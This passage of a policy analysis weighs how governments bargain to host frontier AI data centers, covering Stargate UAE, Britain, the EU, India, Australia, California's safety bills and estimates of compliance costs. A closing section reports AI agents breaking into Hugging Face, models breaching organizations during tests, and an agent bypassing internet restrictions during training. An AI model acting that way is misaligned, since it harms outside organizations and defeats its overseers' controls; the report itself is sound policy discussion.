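In the prolonged war, the UAE ranks sixth of the ten countries. For a US site worth $10 billion, these gaps are $170 million and $780 million. To win the project anyway, the UAE would have to offer about that much in subsidies or other benefits. It can afford to, but a host that already has to compensate developers for the risk of missiles has little room to impose more costs on them, including the cost of meeting safety requirements.

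The assumed insurance costs may be too low. After the fighting started, one estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of coverage, 19 times the earlier price. If that is a yearly rate and an owner insured the whole $3 billion that 100 MW costs at Stargate UAE's prices, the premiums would be $150 million a year. Over twelve years, that is about $1.3 billion in today's money, more than the UAE loses in the prolonged-war scenario. However, prices from the start of a war may not last. Insurers were also reducing how much they would cover, which would lower owners' premiums but leave them with more of the risk.

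The first part of Stargate UAE has been delayed less than expected. In November, nine months after the war began, EnterpriseAM described it as ongoing, but the first 200 MW was still due by the end of the year as planned. Later parts are more likely to be delayed because their design is changing. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, and four of them said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

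Splitting the campus would not necessarily prevent large training runs. Communication between sites would add little time even in Epoch AI's 23-site American design, and distances within the UAE are much shorter. But a split campus could make oversight harder. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and outsiders who estimate computing capacity from satellite images would see less of a site under a mountain.

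### Whether the United States gains from sites in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that they give American companies power they cannot get at home. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will add little to what developers already have at home, but a completed 5 GW campus would add much more, with nearly five times the power of today's largest site.

A second argument is that refusing chips could push Gulf governments toward China. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China supports this. Gulf data centers also continue to depend on American hardware after the first sale, because their owners have to keep replacing chips. If the United States stopped selling, a site in Abu Dhabi would keep running but gradually fall behind. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is a "lock-in" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies, and he doubts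 that a Democratic Congress would reverse it.

Lock-in can also work against the United States. Brookings compares heavy reliance on overseas training sites with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. It thinks AI computing is unlikely to become as concentrated, but warns that Washington could take on new military commitments to defend sites it could not quickly replace. The UAE also has influence as an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The size of these stakes is unclear, though Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing shows that no Gulf investor owns 5% or more of the company.

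Theft is a more immediate concern for frontier models. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND told Transformer that developers would find it significantly harder to secure model weights abroad. Pilz added that American intelligence agencies have less ability to investigate there. A host could also let Chinese customers rent the chips remotely, or train models for them, and officials who only checked that the chips were still in Abu Dhabi would not detect either.

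Brookings therefore recommends deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Under such a policy, a developer could run models it had already released in Abu Dhabi to answer users' questions, but keep training new ones in the United States. The July rule, however, lets the approved companies use their chips in the UAE for either purpose.

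## Case reports: bargaining in Europe, India, Australia and California

Washington could set terms in the Gulf because it controlled the supply of chips. Britain, France, India and Australia have no such control, so they bargain with land, grid connections, tax relief and faster approval. California and the European Union have heard repeated warnings that AI regulation would drive developers away. Companies' later decisions give some idea of how much a government risks by asking for more.

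| Host | Government's offer | What it asked for | What companies said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Faster planning and grid connections, cheaper power | Voluntary cooperation in 2025, five tests for priority sites from October 2026 | OpenAI would consider renting 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | OpenAI paused in April 2026 |
| France | Sites with land permits already in place | Mainly investment | €109 billion of investment commitments | Gigawatt-scale projects still in planning in June 2026 |
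| European Union | Support for up to five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Formal bids, after a consultation | 76 non-binding expressions of interest | No construction by June 2026 |
| India | Twenty-year tax holiday | Service to customers worldwide, with Indian sales through a local reseller | Google and Microsoft had announced large investments before the offer | Too early to tell |
| Australia | Priority in federal assessments | Five expectations on energy, water, jobs and other matters | Operators broadly welcomed them | Too early to tell |

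A tax holiday is part of tax law, so a company that qualifies can claim it. Britain's tests and Australia's expectations are policy, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law, though it loses its priority.

### Britain and Stargate UK

The UK Government promises data center developers faster planning, quicker access to power and lower running costs in areas called AI Growth Zones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the government hopes to bring grid connections forward by up to five years.

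In July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, which OpenAI (2025) presented as a partnership for economic growth. The text, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), covers both infrastructure and safety. Under one section, OpenAI may explore taking part in AI Growth Zones and helping Britain train, evaluate and deploy new models. Under another, it may share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and work with it on safety research.

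The memorandum is by its own terms "voluntary, not legally binding." It does not make building and sharing information conditional on each other, so OpenAI could do either one alone. The institute also did not need a British training site to get access to models. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, when OpenAI had no such site in the country.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the London-based operator Nscale, but made only a tentative promise to build. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider renting them, and might increase the number to 31,000 over time. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that is about 16 MW at first and a little over 60 MW later. Even the full project would have had about 6% of New Carlisle's power, too little for a frontier training site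 by today's standards.

On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project. The company said it would go ahead when "conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Verdict reports that OpenAI had not gone ahead with renting the chips.

Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) report that the regulation in question was mainly copyright. Britain had no law like California's SB 53 for OpenAI to object to. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but it backed away after musicians and writers protested.

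However, copyright is a weak explanation for a project of this kind. Under the High Court's ruling in the Getty case, a company that trains a model abroad can run it in Britain without infringing copyright in the training material. The law would have been an obstacle if OpenAI had wanted to train in Britain, but it would more likely have used a 16 MW site to serve users. Even if copyright was not decisive, OpenAI had a reason to mention it, because the government was still considering whether to change the law.

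High electricity prices are a better explanation for the April 2026 pause, although OpenAI already knew about them when it announced the project seven months earlier. The war in the Gulf may have made future energy costs look worse. OpenAI's finances had also changed, and Bloomberg linked the pause to the company's efforts to rein in its spending plans before a stock market listing.

Events in Norway support the financial explanation. Six days after the British pause, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not concluded a deal for another Nscale site, at Narvik. Northern Norway has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe, and British copyright law does not apply there. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional chips at the site, so the location evidently suited another large customer.

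The operator QTS confirmed that it would still build its own data center in northeast England, according to Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions*. QTS doesn't train models, so copyright would not have worried it, but it depends on the same electricity system.

Britain lost another customer in October, when Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's planned data center at Loughton, near London, because of the site's power supply. TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* reports that the expected grid connection had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale’s UK AI data centre project*. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

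These cases give a British minister good reason to worry about electricity but little reason to worry about safety rules. OpenAI's statement is the only direct evidence that any regulation mattered, and the company had a financial motive for the pause and an interest in changing the law.

### France and the European Union's gigafactories

France has tried to remove delays before developers arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe twelve data center sites with land permitting already complete, and four more near power stations that could connect to the grid almost immediately. Pre-approval saves developers time but keeps the review, and a government could also approve a site's security plan in advance.

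France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments in AI, and it is pursuing a data center venture with the UAE worth more than $30 billion. The commitments cover the AI sector in general, so they don't show how much frontier training France will host. France can offer little relief from model oversight to win these projects, because the EU AI Act sets the duties for developers that sell models in Europe, and a member state cannot waive them.

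The EU's own program has moved slowly. It plans to support up to five "gigafactories" of around 100,000 AI chips each. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. The first chips arrived at Abilene that month, and by December that site was running about as many chips as one gigafactory would have. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun on any gigafactory.

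Publicly funding AI sites could give a government unusual influence over model safety. The EU could refuse to fund a gigafactory unless its users agreed to outside testing, whereas it has no contract through which to require this of a developer renting a private data center. But the condition would have no effect until someone builds the gigafactory and developers want to use it.

The EU is also trying to make private construction easier. A planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple data center capacity within five to seven years and simplify the conditions for building, according to *If you build it, will they come*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. Neither aim requires looser rules for AI models.

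### India's tax holiday and Australia's expectations

In February 2026, India announced its tax holiday for foreign companies that use Indian data centers to serve customers around the world. The companies have to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, a commercial condition unrelated to safety.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW data center more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. Savings that large could move India well up their ranking. They still consider the holiday a poor choice because faster approvals would probably cost the government less.

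It will be hard to tell which projects the tax holiday attracts. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised that December to invest $17.5 billion in India. Both may have hoped for tax relief, but they made their announcements before they had it. If their projects qualify, India will give up tax revenue on investment it had already attracted.

The length of the tax holiday also affects future regulation. India could still pass a safety law that applied to everyone, but it would struggle to add a safety condition to tax relief it had already promised for twenty years. Ohio has the same difficulty with companies whose contracts protect their tax exemptions.

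Australia made a less generous offer and asked for more. In March 2026, it published the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). Federal regulators will give priority to the proposals that come closest to meeting five expectations:

- serve the national interest, including security and control over data
- add clean energy and pay a share of grid costs
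- use water sustainably
- train and employ Australian workers
- support research, including by offering computing to local researchers and start-ups on favorable terms

The expectations apply to new and expanded sites, including large AI facilities, and leave existing legal duties unchanged. Operators are expected to prepare for threats and limit physical and digital access to authorized people. This would help protect model weights, but the document sets no security standard, provides for no inspections, and does not mention model testing or reports on training runs.

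Industry groups broadly welcomed the expectations but asked for more detail, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australian data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026). Operators did not threaten to leave. Australia was in a good position to set expectations because it ranked second in the world as a destination for data center investment in 2024, according to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers*. However, that ranking covers ordinary data centers, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no large AI chip cluster operating in Australia in mid-2026.

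Australia has pursued model safety separately. In May 2026, it agreed with Britain to share expertise, through their safety institutes, on AI risks and testing AI systems. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the Australian institute as still being set up.

Australia is another test of the claim that copyright law repels investment. In October 2025, the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training. Less than two months later, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Australian operator NextDC for a large AI campus in Sydney. The memorandum doesn't commit OpenAI to build the campus, and OpenAI could use it to serve users without training models there. Still, OpenAI cited regulation when it paused its British project, yet it was willing to plan a bigger one in Australia after the government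 there had refused to relax copyright law.

### Altman's warning to the EU

On May 24, 2023, while European legislators were negotiating the AI Act, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and later one in Paris, and it still sells its products across the EU.

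The warning concerned a rule that applies to companies selling in Europe, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by moving a training site. It would have had to give up its European customers, which made the threat expensive to carry out and less believable.

The EU adjusted the law during negotiations, but OpenAI's threat to leave is only one possible reason. OpenAI had already lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and the final law does not treat them that way. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead of binding duties for the most general models. France wanted to protect Mistral, a promising domestic developer, and Germany wanted to protect its own, Aleph Alpha. The legislators kept binding duties anyway, including stricter ones for the largest models. If anything, governments' wish to help their own companies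 seems to have put more pressure on legislators than OpenAI's threat did.

Some companies have withheld products from Europe, at least for a time. Google delayed opening its Bard chatbot to European users until July 2023, about two months after a wide international release, because the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handled both images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both disputes were mainly about personal data, so they do not show that companies would also withhold products over a duty to test for dangerous abilities.

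The EU later postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

Competition for training sites does not explain this delay well, because the postponed rules apply wherever a company trains its models. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it considered unfair to American companies. Any of these could have contributed to the delay. A government may weaken its AI rules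 because it fears losing exports or home-grown companies, even if no data center is at stake.

### California's two safety bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. It would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to test for catastrophic risks, be able to shut the models down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

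OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, the company warned that the bill could cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help them, because the bill also applied to companies with headquarters outside the state. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after the legislature made some of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

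Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, while a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. Google, Meta, many investors, and California members of Congress including Nancy Pelosi had lobbied against the bill. Fear of losing companies probably contributed to the veto, but the public record does not show how much.

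Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed it, while OpenAI had asked him to treat developers that followed comparable federal or European arrangements as compliant. The new law does not require developers to undergo audits or be able to shut down their models, and it does not require operators to check their customers. The customer checks were the part of SB 1047 closest to compute governance, so opponents removed more of that bill than the survival of a safety law might suggest.

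No leading developer is known to have left California because of SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are still headquartered there. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move SpaceX and X, his social media company, to Texas. He blamed a state law about schools and students' gender identity, and a month later he said California should probably pass SB 1047.

The largest training sites are outside California, more likely because of the state's high taxes on data centers and three-year wait for grid connections than because of SB 53. The law applies wherever a developer trains, so building in another state doesn't avoid it, and construction at Abilene and New Carlisle began before Newsom signed it.

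Given this record, legislators have a reason to discount warnings that safety laws will make developers leave. But the laws that passed may have been mild enough for companies to accept. Nobody knows how developers would have responded to SB 1047, because it never took effect.

### Faster approval in return for public commitments

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that governments create a faster approval process for data centers that meet public criteria. Their suggested criteria include clean energy, payment for new power plants and grid upgrades, economic benefits, backup power, and willingness to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. They do not include model safety among the criteria, and recommend pursuing it mainly through international cooperation, including common testing rules and shared standards for data center security.

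Britain adopted a version of this bargain on October 28, 2026. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets tests on electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The government encourages all data centers to meet them, and those it considers "strategic" must do so to qualify for extra help. The government has not yet defined "strategic", as Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) points out.

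The British government's help for data centers is mostly with electricity. Data centers account for about 73 GW of requests in Britain's grid queue, more than the country's peak demand of 45 GW in 2025, though many of these projects will never be built. The government intends to reserve capacity for strategic projects and give them capacity that other projects release. It may also help transfer existing connection contracts to them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) adds that a draft planning policy would create a presumption in favor of approving large data centers. The consultation on it closes on January 8, 2027.

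Strategic operators have to agree on a local investment plan and report their energy and water use every year, according to BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). The most important sites should also help develop British AI hardware. Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* reports that Dan Tomlinson, the growth minister, has said Britain learned from the "free-for-all in parts of the US." Britain was asking operators for more only months after OpenAI's pause, but it was also offering faster access to power, which they needed most.

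Companies have accepted some commitments of this kind elsewhere. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay for the energy infrastructure its Stargate sites need, after a similar pledge by Microsoft. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) notes that many details of both plans were unclear. Local opposition to higher electricity bills gave the companies a reason to make these promises, but no equivalent local campaign exists for model testing.

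A government could still make model safety a condition of a faster connection. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW site more than 100 times as much as the outside audit assumed earlier, so a developer that valued the faster connection would have little reason to refuse.

The British security test would be the easiest place to begin. It already covers cyber standards above the legal baseline and information-sharing with the National Cyber Security Centre. The government could add a standard for protecting model weights and let inspectors check whether operators meet it. Operators can meet this requirement because they control the building and much of the network.

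Model testing is harder to include because Nscale could not have committed OpenAI to a particular safety test at Stargate UK. The government would need a separate agreement with the developer, and would have to update it whenever the operator found a new customer. Rules proposed by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, would partly help by requiring data centers in the grid queue to show that they either have a credible customer or plan to use the site themselves.

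The agreement would also have to be binding, unlike the 2025 memorandum. English planning policy allows conditions on a building permit only if they are relevant to planning, and a test for biological weapons knowledge probably isn't. A contract for priority access to the grid might work better, although the government would need to check that it had the legal power to attach safety terms.

Enforcement is difficult once the site has its connection, because disconnecting a data center that also serves hospitals would be an extreme response to a missed safety report. A government could instead hold a deposit against safety commitments for as long as the site trained frontier models, similar to the commitment fee Ofgem has proposed. Under Ofgem's proposal, the developer of a 100 MW project would provide between £23.8 million and £71.3 million of refundable security and lose it if the project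 ended or broke the rules. A government could also approve power for a large campus in stages, so that a developer that broke its promises would lose the next stage.

California has already obtained safety commitments in return for a different kind of approval. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company signed a memorandum with him. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns in safety decisions, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. Bonta also said OpenAI had committed to stay in California. He had unusual leverage because OpenAI began as a charity under his supervision and couldn't easily have avoided him by moving a data center.

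Offering fast power gives a host country limited leverage, because developers can refuse its conditions if another country offers power just as quickly without them. Britain starts from a weak position because its electricity is expensive. Giving priority to a developer with good safety practices can also delay a grid connection for a factory or a hospital. The bargain works best where a government can shorten the wait for everyone and still offer something extra to projects that accept its conditions.

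## Estimates of what safety requirements cost and whether the losses matter

There are few published estimates of what AI safety requirements cost developers, and official estimates mostly cover the government's own costs. The available estimates suggest that paperwork and testing cost little compared with a training site, but that delays are expensive. Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

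### What the published estimates cover

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules. It covers the most demanding version of the EU AI Act then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the American state laws, the group estimated these additional costs:

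- €644,000 for internal testing, by five extra employees working for more than five months on San Francisco salaries
- €410,000 for outside testing
- €360,000 for technical documentation and quality management

The total, about €1.4 million, is 0.07% of the €2 billion the group expected such a model to cost. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the share rises to 1.34%, because documentation costs the same for any model and testing costs grow slowly with size.

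The Future Society based its cost estimate on interviews with AI companies and testing organizations and on figures from the approval of cars and medical devices, and it called the estimate rough. The price of outside testing is especially uncertain because academics and nonprofits did this work in 2023, and their costs did not reflect a commercial market. The estimate also leaves out the revenue a developer would lose by delaying a model's release during testing.

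*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate covers AI systems in general and predates the act's rules for general-purpose models. For the $32 billion Abilene site, 17% would be $5.4 billion, more than 3,000 times the cost of The Future Society's whole package. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance will be a small fraction of development costs, which is more plausible for companies that can afford frontier training.

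The best official estimate of the work involved in reporting is the US Commerce Department's figure of 5,000 hours a year in total for the companies covered by a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). It expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. The rule would have required American companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The department would then have sent them questions about test results, security during training and the protection of model weights, and given them 30 days to answer.

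Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that the department's estimate comes to 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers, each company would pay about $34,000 a year. Trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Both figures are uncertain. Rinehart notes that official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

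State fiscal analyses mostly describe the regulator's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year to carry out a draft of SB 53 that still included outside audits. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure that would create a much stronger regulator, with power to certify developers' safety plans and delay some increases in AI capability. The measure would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which developers would pay through fees and annual assessments of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. The office thought companies might change their investment plans in response but called this uncertain.

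The cost of audits is harder to estimate. Illinois has the only American AI law that requires them, according to DLA Piper, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the requirement starts in January 2028. The cost will also depend on what auditors do. The Illinois law mainly requires them to check a company's procedures, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates a deeper audit, in which outsiders use confidential information to evaluate a developer's systems and verify its safety claims. The $5 million audit cost in the earlier examples is an assumption, though it is about eleven times The Future Society's figure for outside testing.

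None of these analyses separately estimates the cost to developers of reporting incidents or protecting model weights. Reporting incidents probably takes a similar amount of work to quarterly reporting, as long as incidents are rare. Protecting weights could cost far more, because strict security can slow everything else at a site. In the Carnegie model, security measures that reduced a site's output by 1% would reduce its value by about 1.7%.

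### Direct costs as a share of a site and as delay

The table compares these costs with a 1 GW site that costs $32 billion to build and equip. It uses the earlier estimate that each month of delay costs such a site $450 million to $590 million, and converts euros at $1.10 per euro.

| Requirement | Cost | Share of the site's cost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reporting, official estimate | $34,000 a year | 0.0001% | 3 minutes |
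| Quarterly reporting, highest outside estimate | $815,500 a year | 0.003% | 1 hour |
| Internal and outside testing | $1.2 million per model | 0.004% | Less than 2 hours |
| Outside audit (assumed price) | $5 million | 0.02% | 7 hours |
| One developer's payments to a state safety commission (assumed) | $10 million a year | 0.03% | 14 hours |
| Weight protection that cuts output by 1% (assumed) | $1.7 billion over the site's life | 5% | 3 to 4 months |

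A yearly cost that continues for twelve years has a present value a little over eight times the annual amount. Reporting, testing and audits still cost too little to determine where a developer builds, unless two sites are almost equally good. Even if their actual costs were ten times the estimates, none of them would cost as much in a year as a three-day delay.

The time a requirement takes matters more than the direct cost of complying. If a 1 GW site stood idle while officials read a test report, it could lose $66 million of revenue a day, more than 40 times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for one model. A government can therefore make a requirement much cheaper by hiring enough staff to review reports quickly.

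### The three losses in one example

Competition for a site can lead to a worse location, a wasteful subsidy and a safety requirement whose costs exceed its benefits. Suppose a developer plans a 1 GW site worth $100 billion in state A. State B would take three months longer to supply power, which lowers the site's value by about $1.8 billion, but the developer chooses B because it offers $2.5 billion more in tax relief.

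A federal safety rule applies in both states. It costs the developer about $520 million, made up of $20 million in fees and the cost of opening a month late. State B pays for the tax relief by raising other taxes. Those taxes discourage some work and investment, which costs the economy another 25 cents for each dollar raised. The rule, the tax relief and the 25-cent figure are invented, but the costs of delay come from the Carnegie model.

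Compared with building in A without the extra tax relief or the federal rule, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Change | Developer | Taxpayers in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later power in B | −1,780 | 0 | −1,780 |
| Tax relief in B | +2,500 | −3,125 | −625 |
| Federal safety rule | −520 | 0 | −520 |
| All three | +200 | −3,125 | −2,925 |

The table leaves out the benefit of lower risk. It also leaves out local jobs and other gains from hosting, on the assumption that B gains what A loses.

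The developer comes out slightly ahead, and B's taxpayers pay for everything else. Most of the $2.5 billion compensates the developer for the worse site, and only the rest is extra profit. If B had been the developer's first choice anyway, the tax relief would not have changed where it built, and the economy would have lost only the $625 million. That loss would be $250 million if raising each dollar of tax cost the economy 10 cents, and $1.25 billion if it cost 50 cents.

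In this example, competition wastes $2.4 billion, more than four times what the safety rule costs. But if the rule caused a six-month delay, the delay would cost about $3.5 billion, more than competition wastes.

### How Jones values lower risk

A government must put a value on lower risk before it can decide whether $520 million is too much to spend on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method economists use for other risks of death. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly economic output per person.

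In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. The person should spend on safety until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar could buy. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the remaining risk. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, is v. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a v of about 180. If δ is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right side equals 0.018, and the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

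Jones then adds a formula for how spending reduces risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that money can affect. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

The result is sensitive to these inputs:

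| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people, equal in number to today's population, also count | 29.5% |

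Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school.

In the other third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Roughly, this is the case when the years available, multiplied by the effectiveness of spending and the value of eliminating all the removable risk (in years of GDP), come to less than 1. In the baseline, the result is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3. If money were one-fifth as effective, it would be 0.6.

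The main weakness of using Jones's result to defend a safety law is that he assumes how effectively spending reduces existential risk and bases his estimates of that risk on expert opinion. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even if those researchers are right, the model doesn't show that an audit or a reporting rule would reduce the danger.

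### How small a reduction would justify the cost

Part of Jones's method still works without knowing how effective a rule is, because it is possible to calculate how effective the rule would have to be. A requirement pays for itself if

reduction in probability = cost / (deaths in the catastrophe × $10 million).

For a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans, the deaths have a value of $3,400 trillion. A $5 million audit is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that event by 1 in 680 million. The required reduction is much larger for smaller disasters:

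| Requirement | 50 deaths | 1.3 million deaths | All Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million audit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 680 million |
| $520 million federal rule | Cannot pay for itself | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| $3.5 billion, six-month halt at 1 GW | Cannot pay for itself | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 970,000 |

Fifty deaths is close to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans. The figures leave out people in other countries, property damage and future generations. Including these would lower the required reductions. If the catastrophe were ten years away, Jones's adjustments for age and time would raise the required reductions by about half.

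The audit looks like a good investment if there is even a modest chance that it would help prevent a pandemic. A six-month halt needs a stronger case, but it could be worthwhile if the review had a real chance of finding a dangerous flaw. Neither result is more than weak evidence about whether the reviewers would find one. An audit that never changes a company's behavior does not reduce risk, and nobody could measure a change in risk of 1 in 680 million.

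Because the required reductions are so small, almost any cheap rule can appear to pass the test. A bidding state with 2% of the country's population would need a reduction 50 times as large if it counted only harm to its own residents. Governments would learn more by comparing rules with each other. If spending $5 million on better weight security would prevent more harm than spending it on another audit, the government should choose the security, even though both pass.

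### Delay in a race between developers

The cost estimates above may be far too low for a developer with close rivals, because the Carnegie model leaves out losses from falling behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a better AI model attracts customers and gives a company better tools for building the next one. A delayed site can also become harder to finance, because interest accumulates on its debt and lenders may want to renegotiate.

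Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by three months and earns an extra $1 billion in profit each month from that lead. A three-month review that applies only to the leader lets the rival catch up. If the leader never regains its lead, it loses $60 billion over five years, more than 30 times the cost of a three-month delay at a 1 GW site in the Carnegie model.

However, most of that $60 billion is not a loss to the world. If customers move to an equally good model from the rival, the rival's shareholders gain much of what the leader's shareholders lose. A rule that delays every developer by the same amount would also preserve the lead. The race is therefore a much stronger argument against a rule for one company or one state than against a common rule. The argument still applies when the rival is in a country without the rule, especially if the government cares which country leads.

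### The pauses of 2026

Developers themselves accepted some delays in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment of its latest models for two weeks. It held its largest planned run of this kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments after its models breached three organizations during tests.

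In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the claim that a frontier developer can't tolerate a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work while other developers were free to continue. By contrast, Jones describes the race in Gilson's interview as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to continue and sees little benefit in slowing down alone.

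But a paused run differs from a delayed site because the developer already has working chips, which it can use to serve customers or train something else. A 1 GW site that stood completely idle for two weeks could lose about $920 million in revenue, but these pauses covered only some kinds of work. When a site opens late, the developer has no chips there to use, though it may not have paid for them yet.

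The companies also had their own reasons to stop. Their models had already attacked real organizations, and another incident could have driven away customers or brought lawsuits. They chose what to pause and could decide when to resume. A developer might object much more strongly to a routine government review that had no fixed end and took place before anything had gone wrong.

### Driving training to a careless host

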